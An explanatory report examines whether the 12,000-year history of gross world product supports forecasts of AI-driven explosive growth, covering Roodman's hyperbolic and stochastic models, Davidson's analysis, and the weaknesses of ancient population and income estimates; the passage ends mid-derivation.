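# Long-run world output history as a prior for AI-driven explosive economic growth

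## What is the argument from the history of world output?

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Economic historians have roughly estimated it back to 10,000 BCE, when perhaps four million people lived close to subsistence. Since 1900 GWP has grown by about 3% a year, fast enough to double every 20 to 30 years. Before about 1700 a doubling took centuries, and early on it took millennia. Some researchers think this long acceleration is a reason to take seriously the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up growth again this century, perhaps tenfold. Others expect growth to stay steady, because the richest economies have grown at much the same pace since the nineteenth century.

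Two analysts at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now named Coefficient Giving, wrote the fullest statements of the case for acceleration. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a growth model to the 12,000-year series. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, then examined whether economic theory justifies extrapolating such a model into the future.

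### The argument in order

The argument starts from the observation that economic growth has sped up. In Roodman's series, gross world product (GWP) rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. His figures imply average annual growth of about 0.04% between 1 CE and 1000 CE, 0.3% between 1500 and 1820, 1.4% between 1820 and 1913, and 3.1% between 1913 and 2019.

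On a chart with suitably scaled axes, a single straight line passes close to the whole history of world output, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. A very short equation describes the line. If it is extended forward, output becomes infinite within decades, and Roodman's preferred estimate puts the median date at 2047.

The two analysts conclude only that a forecaster should not rule out very rapid growth before looking at the particulars of AI, because growth has risen enormously before and a simple description of the record has it rising further. Neither believes in infinite output. Very rapid, or "explosive", growth here means GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate, at which the world economy would double in under three years. Electrification took Britain and the United States about seventy years, from 1880 to 1950. Davidson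 (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, estimates that it would have taken seven years at ten times the pace.

### Three kinds of growth, and one equation

Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so doublings come at fixed intervals. At 3% a year they come about every 23 years, for ever. Growth is superexponential when the percentage itself rises over time and each doubling arrives sooner than the one before. That need not end in infinity: Roodman points to a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which growth can keep accelerating and output still stays finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth is the kind of superexponential growth in which the growth rate rises as a power of the level of output, and it does reach infinity at a finite date. In symbols:

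growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is GWP, s is a constant that sets the general pace of growth, and B is the scale exponent, which measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is zero, because size then makes no difference, and hyperbolic if B is above zero. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot introduced the equation in 1960 to describe world population, and predicted, at least partly in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

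The solution is easier to follow by tracking y^(−B), a quantity that shrinks as output grows. Under the equation it loses the same amount, s × B, every year. An economy that starts with output y₀ therefore has, after t years, output of

y = (y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

When the bracket hits zero, y is infinite. A quantity that starts at y₀^(−B) and loses s × B a year runs out after y₀^(−B) / (s × B) years. And since s × y₀^B is simply the growth rate at the start, the wait comes to

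years left to explosion = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

The explosion year is the year in which that wait ends. The formula requires only the exponent and today's growth rate, not an estimate of s or the size of the economy.

With Roodman's preferred estimate of B = 0.55, an economy on the curve growing at 3% a year would reach infinite output in 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The growth rate doubles each time output multiplies by 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, and each doubling halves the time remaining.

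| Years from start | Growth rate | Output (start = 1) | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 61 |
| 30 | 6% | 3.5 | 30 |
| 45 | 12% | 12 | 15 |
| 53 | 24% | 44 | 8 |
| 55 | 30% | 66 | 6 |

Little looks unusual for three decades, and then most of the acceleration happens quickly. This pattern is typical of these curves and makes them hard to test during the slow period.

The same equation reproduces the timing of past accelerations reasonably well. Davidson observes that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. With B at 0.55, the equation gives about 5,500 years for the first rise, 550 for the second, and 55 for a rise from 3% to 30%.

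Sixty-one years from 2019 is 2080, but Roodman's model gives 2047. The dates differ because his model ties growth to the level of output, and his fitted values of s and B imply growth of roughly 7% a year at 2019's output. At 7%, the formula gives a wait of about 26 years. The world economy was growing at less than half that rate, so it had already fallen below the curve that gives the 2047 date.

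The prediction of infinite output matters less than it seems to, because in the worked example the economy passes the 30% threshold when output is 66 times its starting level, six years before it would become infinite. Davidson adds that many other simple curves fitted to the same data also pass 30% within a few decades. It is harder to say whether the real economy could reach 66 times its present size along such a path, since the equation has no term for energy, land or materials.

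### The loop from ideas to people and back

To explain the good fit, both analysts favour a feedback loop in which new ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more new ideas.

Davidson illustrates this with an invented example. Suppose that every 100 new ideas, such as better farming methods or customs that keep people healthier, allow the population to double. A small, very poor population might need 3,000 years to come up with its first 100. Growth then accelerates because the larger population has more people to think of ideas, even though they are no cleverer. The next 100 ideas take only 1,000 years, and the 100 after that take 300.

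The loop requires that more output lead to more people, as it does when food is scarce and a bigger harvest keeps more children alive. Economists call an input accumulable if its quantity rises when output rises, and on this account labour was accumulable for most of history. The loop also depends on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. For example, any number of farmers can use the same method of ploughing at the same time, even though they can't all use the same plough.

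That peculiarity produces increasing returns, meaning that doubling all the inputs more than doubles output. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) illustrates this with a toy economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output per year. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills creates a second copy of the economy, and doubling technology makes both copies twice as productive, so output rises to four units. With four times as much to reinvest, the next generation adds four units to every input, which raises each input from two units to six and output from four to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

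Ideas may also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which would work against the advantages of size. The scale exponent measures the net effect. The estimate of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, implies that the advantages of size were the stronger effect over twelve millennia, if the series and the equation are roughly right.

### The rival record

The record of frontier growth counts against this, and it is shorter but built on much better data. Frontier growth is the growth of income per person in the richest economies, which have nobody to catch up with and must rely on new ideas, new capital and better skills. The United States usually represents the frontier. A chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares US income per person since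 1870 with a line that rises 2% a year. Apart from clear departures during the Depression and the Second World War, income has stayed fairly close to that line for 150 years. Roodman, starting in 1820, gets an average of 1.7%.

Electricity, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that period. They may have kept growth from falling, but they did not raise it. Growth of 2% a year for 150 years multiplies income about twentyfold. On a hyperbolic curve with an exponent of 0.55, that increase should have multiplied the growth rate by about five.

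Extending this record gives a forecast of a calm century, which Roodman sketches. In that forecast, population growth slows to 0.7% a year by 2100 even under the United Nations' high projection, poorer countries finish catching up, and GWP growth settles at 2.5% a year or less.

The two records are compatible because they measure different things. GWP is population multiplied by average income, so it can accelerate through population growth, or through poor countries catching up, while income at the frontier grows at a constant rate. But frontier growth has only recently been steady. In the figures Roodman uses for France, his long-run stand-in for the frontier, income per person rose by about 7% in total between 1500 and 1820, and then about twentyfold by 2019. Frontier growth accelerated to roughly 2% a year and then stopped accelerating, and much of the dispute is about why it stopped.

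Growth theory gives less support to the forecast of steady growth than one might expect. Roodman argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. In the standard textbook models, growth settles at a constant rate because the modeller assumes that technology and labour grow at constant rates. This is a fair criticism of the models, but it doesn't change the 150 years of observations.

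One can accept that growth has been steady without expecting it to stay that way. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) starts from 150 years of 2% growth, yet thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise growth rates. He expects tasks that resist automation to slow the process.

### What the history is supposed to contribute

A prior is the probability a forecaster gives to an outcome before counting the evidence specific to the case. Forecasters with different priors should reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose some finding about AI is twenty times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. A forecaster who began at one in a thousand should move to about 2%, and one who began at one in ten should move to about 69%.

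Davidson turned to history largely to check whether it undermined an estimate by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had put the chance that AI would push GWP growth to 20–30% a year by 2100 at about 80%. If economic history gave strong grounds for expecting 3% growth until then, it would count heavily against her estimate, however good her reasoning about computers. He concluded that history gives no such grounds, though this falls far short of showing that she was right.

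Roodman calls his method the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of comparable cases or periods without using the particulars of the present one. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. For example, a family taking the outside view of its kitchen renovation would estimate the time from how long other people's kitchens took and ignore its own builder's schedule. Roodman says that disagreements between this view and others can be instructive, but he does not claim that it should override them.

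The outside view is hard to apply to world history because there is only one world, with a single record of output. The forecaster must also choose how much of that record to count, and the forecast depends mostly on this choice. Roodman describes the expectation of slow growth as an inside view, built on particulars such as population projections. But simply extending the 2% trend is also an outside view, based on 150 years instead of 12,000. Davidson gives some weight to both records. He relies more on the recent one for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and increasingly on the long one for more distant dates.

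He also argues for humility. To the objection that no large economy has sustained even 10% growth for long except by catching up, he replies that the 3% growth of 1900 would have looked just as outlandish to anyone who knew only earlier centuries. This is a good answer to the claim that explosive growth can never happen. It is much less useful for estimating how likely explosive growth is, because the growth rate has jumped tenfold only about twice in ten thousand years, which would make a jump unlikely in any given century. The hyperbolic equation avoids this problem by measuring time in output instead of years. The world economy doubles more than four times in a century of 3% growth, compared with five or six times in the ten thousand years before 1 CE. Another jump therefore seems nearly due to someone who accepts this measure, but not to someone who counts in years.

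Most people who use the argument adjust the curve's projection. The demographic adjustment lowers it, on the grounds that people in richer countries began having fewer children, so more output no longer leads to more people and the old feedback loop has broken. The AI-labour adjustment raises it again, on the grounds that AI able to replace workers would make it possible to accumulate labour again, because output could buy machines that do the work, including coming up with ideas.

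## Where do estimates of ancient world output come from, and how reliable are they?

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so analysts calculate it by multiplying estimated population by estimated annual output per person. The $1.6 billion at the start of Roodman's series, for example, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each. The 4 million comes from a popular atlas published in 1978. The $400, a little over a dollar a day, is what the economic historian Angus Maddison took to be bare subsistence.

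*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), background research for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run, one by Maddison and one by the economist Bradford De Long.

### How Roodman built the series

For population between 10,000 BCE and 1400 CE, Roodman used the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. From 1500 he used Maddison's figures, and for the most recent years he used United Nations figures. For dates before 10,000 BCE he took three numbers that Edward Deevey published in 1960, beginning with 125,000 people in 1 million BCE. Deevey's figure of 1 million people in 300,000 BCE is a density of 0.012 people per square kilometre multiplied by 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land. A 1984 paper gives half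 a million for an even earlier period, but Roodman noticed that the density and area in that paper multiply to 9.65 million. He kept Deevey's numbers because nobody had clearly improved on them, though he left them out of his preferred estimate.

For income per person, he took Maddison's world averages for 1 CE, 1000 CE and from 1500 onwards, with later revisions for Western Europe. He assumed $400 for 10,000 BCE and all earlier dates.

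| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 $) | GWP (billions of 1990 $) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 404 | 2.0 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 444 | 22 |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 |
| 1000 CE | 265 | 453 | 120 |
| 1500 CE | 438 | 625 | 274 |
| 1700 CE | 603 | 658 | 397 |
| 1820 CE | 1,042 | 712 | 741 |
| 2008 CE | 6,707 | 7,626 | 51,148 |

For most of the record, GWP is close to population multiplied by an assumed income per person. Population in this series grew about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700 CE, while income per person grew only 1.6-fold. Income became the larger factor later, growing almost elevenfold between 1820 and 2008 as population grew about sixfold.

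Even the small changes in early income are mostly assumptions. Of the 21 dates from 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE, only three have an income figure of their own. Roodman filled in the other 18 by assuming that, between one known figure and the next, the logarithm of income moved in proportion to the logarithm of population. For the ten thousand years before 1 CE, his rule works out as

income = $400 × (population / 4 million)^0.041

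Each doubling of population therefore raises income by about 3%, and GWP is proportional to population raised to the power 1.041. Fitting a curve to GWP before 1 CE is almost the same as fitting one to population. Those 18 figures also can't count as evidence that people became richer as they became more numerous, because the interpolation assumed that they did.

The link between population and income also changes at each new Maddison figure. His average income falls from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000 CE, so over that millennium the rule lowers income slightly as population grows. His figure for 1500 is $625, so from 1000 to 1500 the rule raises income by 56% for each doubling of population. Roodman himself points out that income in his series falls along with population between 1300 and 1400, from $551 to $541, although historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

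### Why De Long's series differs

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, used almost the same population figures but estimated income differently. He observed that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when its average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with $1,165 more income per person. This fits the theory of Thomas Malthus, in which population grows only while people have more than they need to subsist.

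If the theory holds, the relationship also works in reverse, and an economist can infer income from population growth. De Long's figures before the nineteenth century come to roughly

income = $340 + $1,165 × population growth in % a year

De Long estimated early incomes from population growth. Growth of 0.1% a year, for example, implies an income of about $457, so his early series contains no separate evidence about income.

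Roodman objects that De Long measured the relationship while the world was escaping from Malthusian limits and then applied it to an age when it had not escaped. De Long's estimates also don't match Maddison's later ones well. De Long estimated that income rose from $404 to $494 over the first millennium CE and then barely changed until 1500, while Maddison estimated that it fell slightly over the first millennium and then rose to $566 by 1500.

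De Long's preferred series also adjusts for new goods. Standard figures value past production at recent prices, but they don't account for the fact that people in 1800 could not buy antibiotics or a telephone at any price. De Long estimated that three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. In some growth models, true output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods, so he multiplied growth since 1800 by an additional factor of four, a choice he described as somewhat arbitrary.

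The adjustment raises the growth in world output between 1800 and 2000 from about 59-fold to about 234-fold. Because De Long anchored the series to modern values, it also lowers the earlier figures, and income in 10,000 BCE drops from $344 to $93. Roodman left the adjustment out because goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, by an amount he could not measure. His choice seems right, since correcting only the last two centuries steepens the curve where it is already steepest. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also used De Long's unadjusted version and called the early income figures crude.

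Roodman's projected explosion year shifts by only nine years when he uses De Long's series instead of his own.

### How much anyone knows about early incomes

Maddison's early figures rest partly on assumptions too. According to De Long, Maddison preferred in the 1990s to assume that between 1500 and 1820 income stayed constant in Asia and Africa, grew by 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and grew by 0.2% a year in Western Europe.

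There is still a good argument that incomes were low, which De Long added when he republished his paper at Equitable Growth as *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). European settlers in the Americas, who had plenty of land and food, roughly doubled in number every generation. But world population grew by only about 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345 CE, so most people must have had barely enough to keep their numbers up. Skeletal evidence supports this, since adult men in pre-industrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, six inches shorter than today.

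This argument supports the series' income levels better than the direction in which they change. De Long also reports that people before agriculture were about as tall as people are now, and that heights show no consistent trend between the invention of agriculture and industrialisation. Income in 10,000 BCE may therefore have been higher than in 1 CE, but in Roodman's series it is 14% lower. A higher starting income would have little effect on the overall curve, because even $800 would only double the first data point, and GWP has since grown about 46,000-fold.

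Scholars have continued Maddison's work since 2010. The latest release of their database, Maddison Project (2023), covers 169 countries up to 2022. It improves the country histories much more than the early world total. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, notes that some country series reach back to 1 CE but the regional estimates start only in 1820. Its own world total from year 1, in *Global GDP over the long run* (2024), still combined the new release with Maddison's 2010 figures.

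The revisions that Roodman adopted for Western Europe raise his estimate of average world income in 1500 to $625, from Maddison's $566. Our World in Data still cited the 2023 release in mid-2026, and no revision from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed the shape of the early curve.

### Why agreement between population estimates proves little

Estimates of early GWP depend mostly on population, so the accuracy of the population atlas matters more than the accuracy of the income figures. The population figures look solid at first sight, since Roodman reports that the many published world totals rarely differ by more than 30% for the same date.

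But these authors copied or adjusted one another's figures and extended them further back, so their estimates are not independent. De Long took his population series from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who had relied on McEvedy and Jones for the years from 10,000 BCE onward and on Deevey for earlier years. Maddison used McEvedy and Jones extensively for the years before 1500. De Long remarked that the close agreement does not show that the estimates are correct, "just that they are the same".

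The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021) shows in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that McEvedy and Jones often had almost no evidence for their population estimates. They admitted to some guessing, writing that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They also said that there was almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and no basis for calculating north-west Africa's population before the nineteenth century. For Burma, their evidence was a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet they gave figures back to 400 BCE.

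They filled the gaps with assumptions about how populations grow. Their figures for Austria rise by 250,000 every fifty years from 1650 to 1800, and for 35% of countries they used the same growth figure from 1 CE to 1000 CE. They also chose their world total for 1 CE partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they expected population to follow. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn the shape of the curve from the data, because it probably makes the record smoother than the history was, so any smooth equation will seem to fit better than it should. Their approach doesn't necessarily exaggerate the acceleration, since Guinnane thinks they favoured a constant growth rate until the late Middle Ages.

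In many places McEvedy and Jones also judged how many people an economy of a given kind could support. Guinnane points out that this makes their population estimates a poor proxy for economic growth, because assumptions about the economy went into them.

Guinnane mainly criticizes research that compares countries, but errors in country figures can also affect world totals. Those errors would tend to cancel out if they were independent, but the atlas applied the same guesses to many countries at once and adjusted the total as well. Maddison replaced only 23% of the country figures for the year 1000 and 40% for 1500. Radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites offer a more independent record of early population, though only for some regions.

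### How large the errors could be

Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017) give explicit ranges for historical population in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*. They maintain HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, which researchers use to model past land use and climate. Their estimates draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones and on Maddison, so they are not an independent check. The team based its wide ranges partly on the spread of published figures and partly on its own judgement, and did not attach probabilities to them.

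Roodman turned the ranges into weights, so that his model would pay less attention to the older data. If h is the margin of error as a fraction, each observation gets a weight of

1 / (1 + 2h²)

The 2 is there because growth is a comparison between two dates, and the population at each of them is uncertain.

| Year | Roodman's population (millions) | HYDE population (millions) | HYDE margin | HYDE range (millions) | Roodman's weight |
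|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 4.4 | ±100% | near 0 to 8.9 | 0.33 |
| 1 CE | 168 | 232 | ±75% | 58 to 406 | 0.47 |
| 1700 CE | 603 | 592 | ±25% | 444 to 740 | 0.89 |
| 1900 CE | 1,563 | 1,643 | ±5% | 1,561 to 1,725 | 0.995 |

Roodman reads the earliest margin of error as ±100%. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues write 95% in their text, but their upper limit of 8.9 million is about twice their central estimate.

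The weights on the ancient figures are generous. An ancient estimate still counts a third as much as a modern one, even when the true value could be anything from almost zero to double the estimate. The error margins cover only population, so the weights ignore uncertainty about income. Roodman also derived the formula, which he calls a rough theory, by assuming that errors at successive dates are independent. That is hard to believe here, because two authors fitted the figures to a smooth curve.

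The most consequential disagreement is over the population in 5000 BCE, which is 5 million in Roodman's series and 19 million in HYDE. In Roodman's series, the population growth rate increases sixteenfold, from about 0.004% a year over the five thousand years before that date to 0.07% a year over the five thousand after it. In HYDE's central estimates, the rate less than doubles, from 0.03% to 0.05%. Both population figures for 5000 BCE are within the range of published estimates, which runs from 5 million to 20 million.

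Some of the acceleration holds despite these uncertainties. Across the full width of HYDE's ranges, population grew by at least 0.37% a year between 1700 and 1900 and by at most 0.15% a year between 1 CE and 1700. Growth over the 25,000 years before 1 CE must also have been extremely slow, because even a steady 0.05% a year would imply a starting population of fewer than a thousand people.

The evidence is much weaker for the period from the beginnings of farming to 1700. HYDE's ranges allow for 406 million people in 1 CE and 444 million in 1700. In that case, population grew more slowly after 1 CE than before. The data therefore show that growth was once very slow and became much faster after 1700, but they don't show that growth rose steadily with the size of the economy in the millennia between.

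## How does Roodman's random-growth model work, and what does it project?

The hyperbolic equation describes a smooth path, but plagues, wars and lucky inventions have repeatedly pushed output off any such path. Roodman therefore used a stochastic model, which includes random shocks and gives a distribution of possible paths instead of one. He finished the paper in June 2020, but it did not appear on arXiv until May 2026. Its projections start from 2019.

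### Why a smooth curve is not enough

The simplest way to fit a hyperbolic curve is least squares, which chooses the curve that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the data. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot did this for world population in 1960. The method assumes that each error has no effect on the next one. If a plague left output below the curve in 1400, the prediction for the next date is still on the curve.

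The effects of real shocks last longer than that. An economy that loses a tenth of its output has less to reinvest. If its growth rate also depends on its size, with an exponent of 0.55, the loss lowers growth from 3% to about 2.8%, and the economy falls further behind its earlier path. A positive shock raises the growth rate, so its benefits compound.

Michael Kremer partly solved this problem in 1993 by predicting the growth between each pair of dates from the population at the earlier date. Roodman builds on that approach but points out that it is inconsistent, because it applies the same simple rule to gaps of every length. If growth over every five-year period follows a simple rule plus a random error, growth over ten years follows a more complicated rule, because the error in the first five years changes the size of the economy at the start of the next five. The inconsistency matters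 for GWP because the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine.

### The equation

Roodman's solution is to write the rule for an infinitely short time and let mathematics add up the steps. His equation is

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is GWP, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. Dividing by Y turns the equation into a statement about the growth rate:

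growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks of typical size σ × Y^(B/2)

The s × Y^B term is the hyperbolic equation from before, and the other two terms are new. The constant δ allows for gains or losses at a fixed percentage rate, such as buildings decaying and people forgetting skills. The last term adds chance through dW, one step of a Wiener process, which is a continuous random walk with independent steps and variance that grows in proportion to time. Random movements therefore partly cancel out over long periods. For a given size of economy, a typical shock over a century is ten times as large as one over a year, rather than a hundred times. The same equation can then cover a gap of any length.

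These are Roodman's preferred estimates, with output in billions of 1990 dollars:

| Parameter | What it sets | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | General pace of growth | 0.000147 | 0.000058 |
| B | How strongly growth rises with output | 0.552 | 0.049 |
| δ | Constant gain or loss per year | −0.000034 | 0.000127 |
| σ | General size of the shocks | 0.0046 | 0.0009 |

The estimate of δ is a loss of about 0.003% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Machines and skills wear out far faster. Roodman suggests such a low rate can make sense if the stock that matters in the long run is ideas, which people rarely lose.

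Roodman chose the form of the shock term because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how random history has been. It probably does, since the modern world economy has been far steadier than the fitted equation implies. With his estimates, a typical yearly shock is about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE and about 10% in 2019, but annual growth in his own data series has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950.

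### How a change of variable makes it solvable

As with the simple hyperbolic equation, the solution comes from tracking output raised to the power −B, which hits zero when output becomes infinite. Roodman defines

X = Y^(−B)

Without shocks, ordinary calculus would give the yearly change in X as −B × s − B × δ × X.

Shocks add a complication. Suppose output is equally likely to rise or fall by 10%. With B at 0.55, X falls by 5.1% if output rises but increases by 6.0% if output falls. The two don't cancel out, so randomness pushes X up on average. The stochastic calculus, which the mathematician Kiyosi Itô developed in the mid-twentieth century, supplies the correction. For this equation it is σ² × B × (B+1) / 2, which does not depend on X. The random part of the change in X is proportional to the square root of X. Putting the pieces together gives

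dX = (b × X + c) dt + √(2a × X) dW

where

a = σ² × B² / 2

b = −B × δ

c = −B × s + σ² × B × (B+1) / 2

This equation is known as the Feller or Cox-Ingersoll-Ross process, after William Feller, who studied it in 1951, and John Cox, Jonathan Ingersoll and Stephen Ross, who later made it popular in finance. Most equations with random shocks have no exact solution and have to be simulated, but this one has formulas that give the probability of each value of X after any number of years, given its present value. Converting X back into Y gives the corresponding probabilities for GWP.

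The change of variable also shows that the shocks delay the projected explosion. In 2019, X was about 0.00207. The preferred estimates make c about −0.0000723 a year, and b is too small to matter. At that rate, X would reach zero in a little under 29 years, compared with about 26 on the curve without shocks. The exact formula gives a median explosion year of 2047.

### Fitting the model to history

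Roodman estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood. For any set of values, he could use the formulas to calculate how probable each GWP figure was, given the previous figure and the time between them. He combined these probabilities across the whole series, with less weight on the older data, and searched for the values that made the actual history most probable.

Roodman compared this method, maximum likelihood, with Kremer's least squares on simulated histories in which the true B was 0.552. The maximum likelihood estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. The least squares estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 and were 0.019 too high on average. Roodman acknowledges that theory guaranteed this result, because he generated the histories with his own equation. The test measures how much precision the method adds if the equation is right, but it can't show whether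 the equation is right.

The model also needs a rule for what happens when X reaches zero and output becomes infinite. A reflecting boundary sends X back up, so output returns to a finite level, while an absorbing boundary keeps X at zero, so output stays infinite and the path has exploded. Roodman tried both, and the absorbing boundary fitted better every time.

Once X reaches zero, where output is infinite, the model keeps it there. Shocks to X are proportional to its square root, so at zero they vanish and only c can move X. Because the estimate of c is negative, X cannot rise again. This absorbing boundary also follows from the finding that growth accelerates strongly compared with the size of the shocks, and it isn't evidence about whether infinite output could last.

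### The four projections

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. Two begin in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. In each pair, one version uses annual figures after 1950 and the other uses one figure per decade, plus the figure for 2019.

| Series begins | Figures after 1950 | Observations | B | Standard error of B | Median explosion year | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
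| 1 million BCE | Annual | 100 | 0.518 | 0.028 | 2060 | 9 |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 38 | 0.630 | 0.041 | 2041 | 7 |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 97 | 0.429 | 0.042 | 2073 | 14 |
| 10,000 BCE (preferred) | Every ten years | 35 | 0.552 | 0.049 | 2047 | 8 |

Roodman only "mildly" prefers the last version. He leaves out the earliest figures partly because they predate language, which developed 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Before language, a new way of making tools may have spread no faster than its inventors' descendants did. The same parameters may not describe growth before and after such a change.

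When Roodman fits the model to all the annual data, including the earliest figures, an economy that starts where humanity was in 1 million BCE has a 97.8% chance of never taking off. He simulated 99 histories from that point. One exploded, and the others never escaped decline. He gives two possible explanations for this odd result. Humanity may have been very lucky, and only lucky histories contain anyone to study them. Or the model may be substantially incomplete, which he says it surely is.

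Roodman uses one figure per decade because annual data contain booms and slumps around a trend. In his model, the next change in output depends only on its current level, so the model can't represent an economy returning to trend after a boom. If the model were fitted to annual data, the slower growth after a boom would count as evidence that size does little for growth. Annual data exist only for the recent period, when output is large, so this would bias B downwards.

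That is a reasonable argument, but moving from annual to ten-yearly figures brings the median forecast forward by 19 years in the longer series and 26 years in the shorter one. Roodman notes that if the model were correct, the spacing of the observations would need no adjustment. The sensitivity is therefore evidence against the model's form as well as a reason to prefer one dataset. Dropping the annual figures also removes 62 observations from a period in which growth did not accelerate.

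The dates are also uncertain in two separate ways. First, the median is an estimate, and in his blog post on the work, Roodman gives it a 95% range of 16 years either side of 2047. Second, shocks would make individual paths differ even if he knew the parameters exactly. With his preferred estimates, 90% of explosions fall between about 2039 and 2059, according to his formula.

### How well the results hold up

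Roodman strongly rejects exponential growth in favour of the accelerating model. He tested it by setting s to zero, which removes the accelerating term and leaves growth at a constant average rate. The test statistic for the preferred series is 61.7, and the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level is 3.8. This is unsurprising, because growth in the series rose from hundredths of a percent a year to 3%. The result rules out a single constant rate for all twelve millennia, but a world that moved from one constant rate to another would fail the same test.

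Roodman tested whether errors in ancient data could drive the projection by lowering all the GWP figures by amounts that reflect their uncertainty, from 63% for the earliest to about 1% for the latest. B dropped to 0.492 and the median projected year moved to 2050. Raising the figures instead, which multiplied the earliest by 2.7, gave a B of 0.616 and a median of 2043.

These checks show that consistently overestimating or underestimating early output would hardly matter. But they shift all the early figures in the same direction and keep the curve smooth, so they don't test errors that would change its shape, such as a population in 5000 BCE of 19 million instead of 5 million.

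Roodman also reports that actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of histories simulated from 10,000 BCE, but he had chosen the parameters to fit that same path. In a harder test, he predicted each observation from the one before and recorded where it fell in the predicted distribution. If the model were right, these positions should be evenly spread and independent of one another. In the preferred fit, they pass the test for even spread, though Roodman warns that 35 observations may be too few to detect a problem. They fail the test for independence (p = 0.007). High positions tend to follow high ones and low positions tend to follow low ones, so growth has had long fast and slow spells that the model doesn't explain.

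### Population and income separately

Roodman also fitted the model separately to world population, to world income per person and to income per person in France.

| Series from 10,000 BCE | B | Standard error | Median explosion year, starting from 10,000 BCE | Median explosion year, starting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.552 | 0.049 | 1527 | 2047 |
| World population | 0.558 | 0.068 | 1831 | 2175 |
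| World income per person | 1.699 | 0.335 | 6822 BCE | 2028 |
| Income per person in France | 0.945 | 0.262 | 6674 BCE | 2065 |

Population behaves much like GWP, as expected from how the series was built. The exponents are almost identical, but the projected date for population is later because its growth is slower. At 2019 levels, the fitted equation gives growth of about 1.2% a year for population and about 7% for GWP. Roodman attributes the delay to the worldwide fall in fertility. The population date is also much less certain, with a standard error of 48 years.

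The method of estimation matters here too. Kremer's least-squares estimate of B for population was 1.03, nearly twice Roodman's.

The model fails when fitted to income per person, which barely changed for thousands of years and then rose steeply. The model can reproduce that rise only with a large exponent. With an exponent that large, income in a typical simulated history becomes infinite before 6600 BCE, although people were still living near subsistence more than eight thousand years after that date.

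Roodman had expected the model to suit these series less well. GWP can feed its own growth because people reinvest part of it, but nobody reinvests income per person as such. A model of income per person would need at least two variables, one for output and one for population. This explains the failure, but it also limits how much the successful fit to GWP can support a forecast. The model describes total output well over a period when output mostly tracked population, but it can't describe the rise in individual incomes, which has been the larger source of growth since 1820.

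### What the exponent implies about new ideas

A single equation for GWP leaves out labour, capital and technology, but Roodman argues that it can still approximate a fuller model. In his fuller model, output depends on several inputs, and people reinvest output in all of them. When such an economy explodes, every input that goes to infinity does so at the same moment, because each one contributes to the growth of the others. Near that point, each input nearly follows the single-variable equation. The estimate of B therefore gives some information about the fuller economy.

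In particular, it suggests how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let φ measure how the existing level of technology affects the amount of new technology that a given investment buys. At zero, the level makes no difference. If φ is negative, each advance makes the next one more expensive. Under some simplifying assumptions, including constant returns to all the inputs other than technology, Roodman derives

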